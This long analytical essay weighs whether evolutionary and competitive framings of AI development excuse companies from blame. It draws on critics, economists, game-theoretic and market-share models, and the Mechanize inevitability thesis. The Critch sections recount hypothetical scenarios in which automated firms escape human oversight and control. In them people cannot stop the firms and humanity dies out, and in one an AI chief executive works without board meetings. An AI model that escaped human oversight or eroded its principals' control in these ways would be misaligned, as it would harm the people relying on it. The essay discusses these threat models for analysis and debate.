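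Jedlička's complaint also differs from the charge that the framing hides those in power. He objects mainly to the absence of strikers, voters and rioters, not executives. A scenario could name every chief executive in the industry and still portray everyone else as passive. His argument does give some reason to expect readers to see the outcome as inevitable, because if no one in the story opposes it effectively, they may conclude that no one could.

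### Talk of inevitability

Two advocacy organisations make the claim about inevitability directly, though they apply it to AGI rather than natural selection. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, says that talk of AGI gives the present course of AI a "veneer of inevitability", on the reasoning that if one company fails to build it, another will. The institute argues that AI companies gain from this belief, since the promise of AGI justifies investment on a vast scale. Its example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed data centres' harm to the climate by saying that people are not set up to solve climate change by coordinating. In his view, building more data centres is the better bet, because a future AI might solve the problem.

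The German organisation AlgorithmWatch agrees. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp object that forecasters first assume AGI might arrive, then treat its arrival as given, and finally let it constrain every other policy. They ask, "What agency does this framing give citizens and their governments?" They would rather treat AGI as a possible result of policy, one that governments could promote or avoid.

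Hendrycks would answer that his account gives governments a large role, since he wants them to regulate AI and negotiate treaties. The objection is stronger against writers who ask only how to align a superintelligence with human values and never ask whether anyone should build one.

Neither organisation offers evidence about what readers conclude. Barkett says his method has the same limit, since it can show what an essay is designed to do but not whether it persuades anyone. These critics rely on interpretation, although experiments can test how wording affects readers.

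### Three manifestos

The AI industry and its doomsayers write as if the future were settled, and so do others. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts. *The Problem* is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superhuman AI could kill everyone. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to go faster. The third is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on the harms AI already does to marginalised communities.

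Oldenburg and Papyshev examine each text's vision of the future, its view of society, the role it gives to science, and its account of how far people can change what happens. On the last point, they find some determinism in all three. MIRI predicts catastrophe unless governments intervene drastically. Andreessen rejects determinism in theory but assumes that free markets and technology lead to prosperity and that nothing else does. DAIR says that people can reshape or refuse AI, but Oldenburg and Papyshev read it as holding that AI will otherwise deepen existing inequality.

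Their comparison is a useful warning to critics, but the word "determinism" overstates what it shows. Two of the three forecasts contain the word "unless" or something equivalent. MIRI calls for a global "off switch", so it must think that somebody could press it. Under the distinction between conditional and unconditional inevitability, MIRI, DAIR and Hendrycks all make conditional claims. Critics can fairly object that a condition is too demanding, or that an author recognises only one way out, but neither fault amounts to believing that the future is fixed.

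The study also uses only one text from each camp, so it can't show how common these attitudes are. It goes further, saying that some critical scholarship treats the harms of AI as so deeply embedded that governing the technology would be futile. It cites two books there but quotes neither. It then describes the same camp as favouring regulation and credits it with informing the European Union's AI Act. People who thought regulation futile would be unlikely to try to shape it. The charge of fatalism may still be fair to particular critics.

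Evolutionary language doesn't by itself commit a writer to leaving companies alone. Andreessen's manifesto praises markets as "an exploratory, evolutionary, adaptive system" and treats regulators as an obstacle. Hendrycks describes competition in similar terms but concludes that governments should restrain it.

### Mystery as an excuse

*Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) is the best-known statement of the claim that attention drifts away from decision-makers. Its title refers to a way of talking about deep learning that presents the systems as both magical, in the sense that science cannot yet explain why they work so well, and accurate enough to reveal people's identities, emotions and characters. Institutions may then let the systems' classifications determine how they treat people, without much argument.

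Campolo and Crawford give the example of AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A reporter called one of its moves "beautiful" and said the machine was capable of genius. Campolo and Crawford reply that the program had learned from a huge collection of earlier games and performed mathematical optimisation on a scale no human player could match. Describing it as an alien genius draws attention away from the company that built it and the computing power the company paid for.

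Their other main example has more serious consequences. In 2018 two Stanford researchers, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, trained a system to guess sexual orientation from photographs on a dating website. It was right 81 per cent of the time for men and 71 per cent for women, compared with 61 and 54 per cent for human judges. The researchers could not fully explain the result, and suggested that faces contain more information than the human brain can interpret. Campolo and Crawford object that the impressive scores distracted from the researchers' own decisions. They had included only white faces, treated gender as binary, and chosen to build the classifier at all, although some countries punish homosexuality. The makers of such systems can later defend themselves by asking "how could we have known?" if the results are treated as mysterious.

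A developer who uses this defence appeals to mystery and says that nobody could have foreseen the harm. A Darwinian account might provide nearly the opposite defence, that everybody could foresee the harm but no developer could stop without losing to competitors. Hendrycks makes the appeal to mystery harder to use, because he predicts deception and loss of control and explains why competition would produce them. Campolo and Crawford therefore show that a description of AI can help developers avoid blame, but not that the Darwinian description does.

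### Decoys

A more radical version of the argument holds that much criticism of AI is also misdirected. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, describe five "decoys", topics that occupy critics while a small group of connected firms and financiers gathers money, data centres and political influence, and arranges the industry to suit itself. The decoys are what AI really is, whether its progress is inevitable, which jobs it will disrupt, whether it is safe and how to regulate it.

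The inevitability decoy works partly because AGI's promoters can respond to a missed date by setting a new one and asking for more money to remove the obstacles. This makes a risky investment look necessary. Vertesi and colleagues count even consultation with affected communities as part of this decoy, since asking people how a system should treat them can imply that the system is coming regardless.

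Vertesi and her colleagues support the charge that talk of inevitability hides who decides, but their account makes it harder to single out one decision-maker. They think critics are wrong to focus on chief executives, because boards, finance chiefs and investors limit what a chief executive can do, and these people make the important deals with politicians in private. In their view, replacing one famous person would leave this arrangement intact. They suggest taxing capital gains more heavily, closing tax loopholes and enforcing competition law, which would affect the whole group.

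Barkett reasons similarly about the two essays. Altman and Amodei differ in personality and lead competing firms, but their essays have the same structure. He concludes that their companies' position draws them towards that structure, though he allows that imitation and market pressure may also contribute. Defenders of the Darwinian framing offer the same kind of structural explanation. The critics can therefore object to explaining behaviour by position only when the explanation leaves out who occupies the position, who created it and who could alter it.

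The critics' own prose sometimes fails that standard. Vertesi and her colleagues write that "The Project of AI commands and conceals a profound infrastructural disruption". The subject of that sentence is an abstraction, but they name many of the firms and people behind it elsewhere in the paper, just as Hendrycks names governments and companies in his recommendations. A single sentence with no person or organization as its subject is therefore no more reason to dismiss Hendrycks than to dismiss his critics.

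If debates about safety, regulation and public consultation are all decoys that strengthen the industry, it is also hard to say what evidence would show that a criticism had worked. A law that forced a company to withdraw a dangerous model would be a success by most standards, even if the company's investors kept their influence.

### Whether governments use the excuse

The last premise is that the framing reduces pressure on decision-makers. The AI Now Institute says that talk of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" by treating the race as though it had its own momentum. But in the same passage it calls the American government under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump the industry's "chief enabler", ready to keep American firms ahead through investment, executive power and a refusal to regulate.

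These descriptions are consistent if the excuse is for not regulating, since a government can do a great deal for an industry while saying that nobody can restrain it. But the institute has shown only that the excuse is available. To show that claims of inevitability weakened the pressure on governments, it would need a case in which officials were likely to regulate but held back because they or their voters believed regulation was pointless. Officials who already wanted to help the industry would have behaved the same way without that belief.

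AI Now extends the charge to people who warn of human extinction, arguing that they make AI sound all-powerful and so encourage an arms race. Their warnings plausibly do have that effect, but they also lead some readers to demand regulation, which most people who give such warnings want.

### Believing in a race

One form of the charge holds that executives and officials will start a race if they believe they are already in one, whatever ordinary readers think. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which depositors wrongly believe that a sound bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money and so make it fail.

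Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this kind of worry to AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of a real race and of somebody winning it. They argued that talk alone could make cooperation harder and help bring about a real race, in which developers would neglect safety to go faster. They also recognised that companies and governments were already competing.

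A simple model shows when the belief matters. Two companies each decide whether to race or hold back. Each values the outcomes as follows: 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Let $p$ be the probability that a company assigns to its rival's racing. Racing then has an expected value of $3(1-p)+2p = 3-p$, and holding back has an expected value of $4(1-p) = 4-4p$. The company does better by racing when

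$$3-p > 4-4p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Both companies would prefer that neither race, but each will race if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to. A speech or article that raises this probability, $p$, from 0.2 to 0.5 for both companies is therefore enough to start a race.

Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 5 rather than 3, because the winner takes most of the market. Racing then has an expected value of $5-3p$, which exceeds the $4-4p$ for restraint whatever the company believes. In this case talk makes no difference, and only a change in the payoffs, such as a fine or an enforceable treaty, would stop the race. Critics who blame the language of competition are assuming something like the first case, while those who blame competition itself are assuming something like the second. We can only find out which is closer to the truth by looking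 at what companies do when they have good reason to expect restraint from others.

The Vertesi paper adds that belief in the race can be profitable. Advocates of rapid AGI development compare the contest with China to the Manhattan Project or the space race, but leave out the guilt of the nuclear scientists who later campaigned against proliferation. The comparison helps companies ask governments for support and makes objections seem unpatriotic or dangerous. Neither this paper nor Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's measures how much of the competition comes from such talk and how much from the pursuit of customers, researchers and military advantage.

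The same warning can also have opposite effects on different people. An executive who reads that unrestrained competition favours dangerous AI may conclude that rivals will not hold back and decide to go faster. A legislator who reads it may conclude that all the companies need a common rule. The same text can therefore become either Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy or Jedlička's self-defeating one, so a writer who describes competition should say, in the same place, who could end it.

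### A company named by name

In 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). This is a counterexample to the charge, because the statement names a company and accuses it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The centre counted more than a thousand signatures within a week, according to its newsletter *AISN #86* (2026).

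A Darwinian could easily explain the decision. A company that promises to pause while its rivals continue will fall behind, so competition favours companies that make no such promise or abandon it. The centre blamed the company, though it could have presented the change as another example of selection.

This is good evidence that someone can explain AI risk by natural selection and still hold a particular company to account. It counts against the claim that the Darwinian framing commits people who use it to excusing the industry. Even on that point the evidence is limited, because an organisation's statement is not the same as its director's argument, and this one came more than three years after Hendrycks's paper. He might also have written a less fatalistic forecast in 2023 if he had been thinking about a particular company's choices.

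The statement is very little evidence of how Darwinian accounts of AI affect readers. Many signatories may never have read one, and those who had may have paid unusual attention to its conditions. Nobody knows how many people read such an account, decided that Anthropic was only doing what any company would do, and didn't sign.

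## The reply that selection reveals pressures on any actor in the same position

Anthropic may have done only what any company would do. If campaigners got its chief executive dismissed for dropping the promise to pause, the successor would face the same rivals, investors and customers, and might well make the same choice.

Defenders of the Darwinian framing can therefore reply to critics that blame can itself mislead, even when the facts behind it are correct. Blaming a person suggests that a better person in the same job would have acted differently. If that is false, people will work to replace executives and leave alone the conditions that every executive faces.

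The reply combines two claims. The first is that any actor in a given competitive position would act in roughly the same way. The second is that an actor who behaves differently will not keep the position for long. The second can be true even if the first is false. In the Pentagon case, for example, the companies did not all behave alike, but the one that kept its restrictions lost its place.

### Survival without foresight

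The claim about survival has a long history in economics. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, showed how to predict which kinds of firm would become common without knowing what their owners were thinking. Economists usually assumed that firms choose whatever maximises profit. Alchian objected that nobody can follow this rule when the future is uncertain, because each action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. But however owners make their decisions, firms that lose money close and the profitable ones remain.

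He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long the only cars still moving are on that road. An observer might call their drivers wise, though they were just lucky. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of travel changes even though no driver has changed route.

Firms can behave like the travellers. Suppose wages rise, and every employer surveyed says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers for each unit of capital. An economist could predict this without finding any employer who planned it. Similarly, if safety testing delays AI products and customers will not pay for it, developers that test less will gain market share, even if no executive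 decided that safety was unimportant.

Alchian accepted that people plan. In his account, firms copy whatever seems to have worked for others, and some discover improvements by accident when they copy imperfectly. Imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection. How common a practice becomes depends on how likely somebody is to try it and how likely it is to survive once tried. Success is also relative, since somebody wins a race even if none of the runners try hard. An industry of careful AI developers would therefore still have winners, as long as no careless developer entered it.

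Alchian supposes in his example that "gasoline supplies were now moved to a new road", but he doesn't say who moved them. This didn't matter for his purpose, which was to show that an economist could predict the effects of a tax or a wage rise whether or not the firms understood them. But for anyone who wants to change the traffic, whoever moves the petrol matters more than any of the drivers.

Economists have also found that selection predicts behaviour less reliably than it appears to. Tjalling Koopmans warned that economists who believe in profit maximisation because of selection should assume the selection itself, and not "the profit maximization which it implies in certain circumstances". Blume and Easley later modelled firms that grow by retaining their earnings, and concluded that his concern was justified. A writer who expects competition to favour reckless AI developers should likewise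 show how recklessness leads to growth.

### Positions with little room for choice

The philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn asked in 1994 when an actor's position is enough to explain what the actor does. Protevi (2016) summarises their answer in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*. They thought that rational choice theory, which explains behaviour as the pursuit of preferences, often worked better as a theory of people's surroundings than as a theory of their psychology, which is how it is usually understood. An economist can attribute an interest in profit to a firm because of the market it is in, and would find the same pattern if the firm had a different owner.

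They thought the theory worked only in some settings and was most credible "under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained". Political parties that ignore votes lose office, so they are more predictable than voters, who can vote on a whim and lose nothing. Peasants on the edge of starvation avoid risks, whatever their temperaments, because one bad harvest could kill them.

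AI companies vary widely by this standard. A start-up with three months' money left is in something like the peasant's position. Google, whose advertising business is hugely profitable, can afford to turn down a contract, and it did so in 2018. The companies with the most advanced models often have rich parent companies or eager investors. Their executives may still feel desperate about falling behind, but that doesn't prove they have no choice.

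### Free choices and narrow outcomes

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, applied similar reasoning to whole societies. He thought that scholars used "technological determinism" mostly as a term of dismissal, and in 2015 he proposed a mechanism that would make a version of it respectable. He called it military-economic adaptationism. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Engineers, companies and governments choose among many possible technologies and ways of organising them, for reasons that may include taste, politics and religion.
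2. Some of these choices bring more wealth or military strength than others.
3. Groups that make the advantageous choices expand at their neighbours' expense, and some neighbours copy them to avoid that fate.
4. Over a long period, the arrangements that last come to resemble one another, although people chose freely at the first step.

Dafoe used this to resolve a dispute between determinists and constructivists, who explain a technology's form by the aims and conflicts of the people involved. Both can be right, at different scales. A historian who studies one invention finds arguments, compromises and accidents, while one who compares armies over three centuries finds that they came to use much the same weapons. The scale of analysis is the most prominent of Dafoe's scope conditions, the circumstances in which each kind of explanation holds.

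The mechanism also works only if actors who choose differently lose out to competitors. Japan's rulers restricted gun-making in the seventeenth century and could keep doing so for two hundred years because the country was at peace and no foreign army threatened it. American warships arrived in 1853, and twenty years later Japan had a conscript army and its first railway.

The essay *No True Scotland* suggests that more technological routes are viable than people assume, based on cases of premodern societies that took surprisingly different ones. It acknowledges that such cases may not tell us much about the modern era. Many of those societies had fewer rivals within reach than a modern state has, so on Dafoe's account they had more freedom.

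The mechanism gives fair reason to expect that, without an agreement, rival military powers will all adopt AI in some form. It is a poor guide to what one laboratory will do next year, because it doesn't predict well over such a short period or for such a small actor. Dafoe also treated his theory as a special case of a broader one, in which technologies may be selected for qualities other than wealth and military strength. Those qualities could include safety.

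### Processes that continue whoever takes part

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) applied the idea to AI catastrophe. Critch calls a process "robust" if it continues when someone disturbs one participant, and "agent-agnostic" if it matters little who performs which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times. It may even be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one member out of it.

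In his first scenario, several companies sell software that does the work of managers. Firms that do not use it fall behind, so nearly all adopt it. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, and robots replace their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap that lawyers cannot show that consumers have suffered any harm. The firms stop using ordinary banks, which are too slow, and auditors lose track of what the firms are doing. By the time people are certain that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on the firms and cannot stop them. Industry eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

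Critch then wrote two more versions of the story with different actors, and humanity dies out in all three. In the second, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on how the firms spend their money. Some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and the stricter countries must follow or lose importance.

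The three versions make the idea clear, but they are not evidence for it, since Critch decided how each one would end. They do show that a defender would have to establish that the competitive pressure would survive a change in who does what. Critch describes the pressure as a control loop, somewhat like a thermostat. Firms that automate slowly lose business to firms that automate quickly, so the economy returns to the same course after a disturbance. But people can adjust the loop, as they can a thermostat, and Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and designing more cooperative ways for firms to deal with one another.

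Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept and comments online as tkgilbert, explained that the concept directs attention to roles and market structure, including monopolies, unions and the likelihood that an industry will capture its regulator. This focus does not imply that nobody makes decisions. Critch regards explanations in terms of agents and in terms of processes as compatible, just as chemistry and biology can both describe the human body.

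Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what their users want, replied that competition was not the main problem in these stories. He agreed that better cooperation would help, but argued that competition explains only why automated firms would produce and invest a great deal, not why they would stop using the proceeds to benefit their shareholders. A firm whose AI served its owners could compete just as hard and still make sure they had food and air. He concluded that the AI systems in the stories must have been misaligned, and that aligning each system separately would largely prevent the disaster. He expected any harm from competition among well-aligned systems to come through something more specific, such as war or a scramble for resources in space.

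Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. He imagined an automated chief executive that regularly consults its board. The board notices that the meetings slow the company down and tells the system to manage without them. The system warns that it will serve the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. The boards of other companies all do the same, though each wishes the others would stop. Small faults also accumulate, just as 0.9999 is nearly 1 but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nearly 0.

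Christiano and Critch disagree mainly about how much a company gains by neglecting human interests. Christiano thought that protecting those interests would put a company at very little disadvantage, even in the long run. Critch accepted this for the long run but thought the advantage of neglecting them could be large early on, when it would decide who got ahead. Christiano's objection also matters for responsibility, because if better alignment would prevent the disaster, developers who skimp on it are making a difference, even if each feels replaceable.

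### The slope and the avalanche

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) made this case to policymakers in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. People commonly divide AI risks into misuse, in which someone does harm on purpose, and accidents, in which a system does something unintended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which assumes that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. They suggested that after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

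Their example of how structure affects AI is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared a car that braked too readily would look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

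Zwetsloot and Dafoe's explanation is structural, but it still involves people's decisions. It shows why hiring better engineers might not have been enough. The crash fits the avalanche analogy less well, because it would probably not have happened if one team had left the brake on. To show that any team would have turned the brake off, Zwetsloot and Dafoe would have needed to look at other companies under similar pressure, which they did not do. Their point is easier to defend as a claim about the general level of risk, that some company will probably cut a corner like this one while careers and funding depend on impressive demonstrations.

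They still thought something could be done. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the incentives for everyone at once. This is harder between countries, but they cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as cases in which governments succeeded.

The word "structural" can still mislead. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said the word suggested to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. He noted that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing for them. A causal explanation does not settle the moral question of whether pressure excuses anyone. The category is also hard to delimit, since nearly every accident in an industry has some structural cause. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*,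 which links the category to Critch's processes, warns that its boundaries are vague if it means risks in which structural causes are especially important.

### A market of cautious and reckless developers

A small model shows what the reply gets right. Cautious developers start with 90 per cent of a market and reckless ones with 10 per cent. In each round the cautious developers' business stays the same size, a growth factor of 1.0, while the reckless developers' business grows by a factor of $g$. After $t$ rounds the reckless share is

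$$\frac{10\,g^{t}}{90+10\,g^{t}}.$$

Let $g$ be 1.2 at first. Then suppose that a government imposes a penalty from the start that cuts it to 0.95.

| Rounds | Reckless share, no penalty | Reckless share, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 21.7% | 7.9% |
| 12 | 49.8% | 5.7% |
| 13 | 54.3% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 81.0% | 3.8% |

Without the penalty, the reckless developers' combined market share passes half in round 13. The formula has no term for who runs these companies, so replacing all their executives with people who would run them in the same way would not change the table.

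The penalty must bring the growth factor below 1.0 for the reckless share to shrink. If it cuts the factor only to 1.05, the reckless developers still take over, in round 46 instead of round 13. If the government waits until the end of round 13 to cut the factor to 0.95, the reckless share takes another 47 rounds to fall back to 10 per cent, because it shrinks much more slowly than it grew.

The model also quantifies the disagreement between Christiano and Critch. If recklessness adds only 0.1 per cent a round, rather than 20 per cent, the takeover needs about 2,200 rounds, which would give people a long time to notice and respond.

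Whoever the developers are, a legislature that sets the penalty factor at 0.95 gets a different industry from one that sets it at 1.05 or does nothing. This seriously limits the defenders' reply. They may be right that replacing one executive would accomplish little, but in the same model legislators have a great deal of influence over the result.

Critch's third scenario contains a possible answer, because governments compete in it too. A country that penalises reckless developers may lose them to one that does not, in which case legislators seem as replaceable as executives. This is sometimes true, but a government can also penalise the sale of a product within its borders, which a developer cannot escape by moving its headquarters. A country with many rich customers can do this more easily than a small one, so governments are not interchangeable.

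### Markets with few firms

The model assumes that reckless developers stay reckless. Suppose instead that after each round of growth every reckless developer has a 5 per cent chance of getting a leader who makes it permanently cautious. If there are thousands of small reckless developers, about one in twenty reforms each round. This delays the takeover from round 13 to round 21 but does not prevent it, and an observer could predict when it will happen without knowing who the leaders are.

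Now suppose a single company accounts for the whole reckless 10 per cent. The chance that it is still reckless after 13 rounds is $0.95^{13}$, or about 51 per cent. If it is, the takeover happens on the original schedule. If it has reformed, no reckless developer is left and there is no takeover. The pressure is the same in both markets, but in the second the outcome depends on who runs one company.

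The most advanced part of the AI industry looks more like the second market, since only a handful of companies can afford to train the largest models. Personal discretion may therefore outweigh selection there, at least for some years. Alchian's argument relied on having many varied participants, so that at least one would happen to choose a strategy that succeeds. With only four or five companies, there might be none that tries the reckless strategy, or none that tries the safe and profitable one.

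Having few firms also makes it harder to learn from the winners. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, more than a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, each with one player who had led the whole time by luck alone. If one reckless AI company outlasts three cautious ones, recklessness may have helped it, or it may have been lucky.

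### What counts as the same position

The same-position claim also needs a definition of the position. "Any AI company would have done it" might mean any company with rivals, which is almost certainly false, since companies with rivals do many different things. It might mean any company with the same rivals, cash, owners, contracts and legal duties, which is more plausible. Or it might mean any company that also has leaders with the same beliefs and values. That version is nearly true by definition, but it doesn't show that the leaders made no difference.

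The middle version is the one worth testing because it changes the people and holds everything else fixed. It is also narrower than it sounds, because companies that sell the same product can be in different positions. For example, investors may be able to dismiss one company's chief executive, while the founder of another controls most of the votes. Evidence that the first company had to follow its competitors would not show that the second did.

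The people in a position also create some of its features. Founders decide how much voting power to sell. Executives take on debts that they will need fast growth to repay, and they lobby for or against laws that would constrain them. A chief executive who spent years opposing a safety law can't simply treat its absence as an outside pressure.

In a small industry, each company creates much of the competitive pressure on the others. If three developers compete, each supplies half of the competition that each of the other two faces. When one speeds up in response to this pressure, it also adds to it, and the other two can then say that company left them no choice.

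## The argument that AI's course is fixed, so nobody is at fault for building it

A company that says its rivals left it no choice usually implies that it would have preferred to do something else. Some people who build AI have no such regret. They think nobody ever had a choice about how the technology would develop, and that the outcome will be good.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) state this view most clearly in *The future of AI is already written*. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all valuable work. They compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley". People can put barriers in the stream, but the water will reach the valley floor anyway.

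### From the tech tree to full automation

Their argument has five steps:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses. People discover this "tech tree" and do not design it.
2. No society can permanently refuse a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages.
3. AI that replaces workers will eventually have such an advantage over AI that assists them. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.
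4. Full automation will therefore come, and "the only real choice" is whether to hasten it or wait for others to start it.
5. Its benefits will probably far exceed its costs, so hastening it is better.

Barnett and colleagues say that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now". This claim of unconditional inevitability is close to Bimber's law-like determinism. Hendrycks expects similar competitive pressures but thinks people can still escape them.

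Mechanize's founders have a commercial interest in the conclusion, because their company builds simulated workplaces where AI companies train their models. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025), they estimated their potential market at about $60 trillion a year, the total wages of the world's workers. Their essay on the future ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. In August 2026 Google proposed a $1.5 billion deal for the company's technology and staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the evidence.

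### Evidence that inventions come when they are due

Much of that evidence consists of inventions that two people made independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same process for smelting aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

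These cases show that the world would have had cheap aluminium without Hall, but not that people make every invention as soon as they can, because a list of simultaneous inventions leaves out those that nobody made. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives a counterexample in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up weaving, appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for five thousand years.

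Barnett and colleagues also compare Spain with the Aztec empire. The two societies had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, cities on a grid, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and standing armies. The comparison works at that level of description but fails at a finer one, since only Spain could send an army across an ocean in 1519. Drago points out in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs also put wheels on toys but not on carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago answers that a wheelbarrow doesn't need one.

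This reasoning also risks being circular. In *No True Scotland*, Maas objects that if only societies with certain technologies count as civilisations, then all civilisations will have them by definition. Cahokia, in North America, was a complex, hierarchical society without writing. The surviving evidence is also skewed towards people who built in stone. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall near modern Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down.

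The essay's only evidence about AI is the date of GPT-4. It infers from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train the model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. But Drago notes that Google had chosen to publish the design such models are based on, and that OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. AI could also have arrived earlier. Maas suggests that research on neural networks may have lost decades because early funding and hardware favoured a rival approach, and in the early 1990s the US defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think". The date of GPT-4 therefore seems to have depended on many decisions, even if somebody would perhaps have built something like it eventually.

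### Inevitable, good and blameless

People often treat three claims about AI as one: that it will happen, that it is good, and that those who build it are blameless. None of these claims implies another. Earthquakes, for example, are inevitable but bad. If a technology is good, its builders deserve thanks and don't need an excuse.

Two other prominent advocates of AI, Richard Sutton and Marc Andreessen, combine the claims differently from Mechanize. Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and error, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview why he expects AI to succeed humanity. Andreessen made his case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023).

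| | Will it happen whatever people do? | Is it good? | Are its builders blameless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | Yes | Yes, probably by a wide margin | They do not say so |
| Sutton | Yes | It could be good or bad, but people should think positively about it | He does not discuss it |
| Andreessen | No, the future is open | Yes | He blames those who slow AI down |

Sutton's argument for succession has four premises. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. They will not stop at the human level. And over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

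The first premise describes a condition that people could change without a world government, since countries that disagree about most things have still signed treaties on particular weapons and chemicals. The conclusion is also broader than it sounds, because Sutton predicts succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans". A future in which people with improved brains run the world would fulfil his prediction.

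He told Patel that the outcome might be bad and that people should try to make it good, while accepting that they have limited control. He is less guarded in the abstract of a later talk, *The future of AI* (2026), where he suggests that people can see AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step", and that if so they should embrace it. But it doesn't follow from AI's being inevitable that people should embrace it. Perhaps he means "big step" to imply that the change is an improvement, but then he needs an argument for that.

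Sutton has also heard the argument that AI's course is not fixed. At a 2023 conference session in Toronto, he urged people not to resist the rise of AI. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat lists among the session's points of agreement that history is full of unforeseen downturns and that individual decisions can therefore matter.

Andreessen hardly belongs with the other two. He quotes the physicist David Deutsch's remark that the future is "open, not predetermined" and that "we are all responsible for what it holds". He calls deaths "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but somebody stopped that AI from existing. He also complains that opponents of nuclear power prevented its large-scale use, which he considers perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. Mechanize plays down nuclear power as a precedent for controlling technology, but Andreessen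 treats it as a warning that people can prevent the large-scale use of AI too.

Barnett and colleagues come closest to claiming blamelessness when they write that the alternative to hastening automation is to "wait for others to initiate it in our absence". This begins a replacement argument, whose moral force is a separate matter. But they also want to bring automation forward. If they succeed, they will be causally responsible for whatever happens in the years when automation exists because of them. They can't consistently take credit for cures that arrive early while excusing early job losses on the grounds that the jobs would have gone anyway.

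They argue only briefly that automation is good, saying they expect great material abundance and medical advances that could extend billions of lives. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance that wages will fall below subsistence level at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Barnett doesn't conclude that people would starve, because they could live on investments, welfare or charity, and Mechanize points out that rich countries already redistribute a great deal of income. Drago answers that most states that live off oil treat their people badly, because those states don't depend on their people's work. Even if automation is certain, whether most people will be able to live off it depends on laws and political decisions that nobody has yet made.

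### Technocalvinism

Drago calls the Mechanize view "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who will be saved and who damned. He means the belief that technology's course is preordained and that people are therefore blameless for what they build. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI to work on behalf of individual users, so he has a commercial interest as well.

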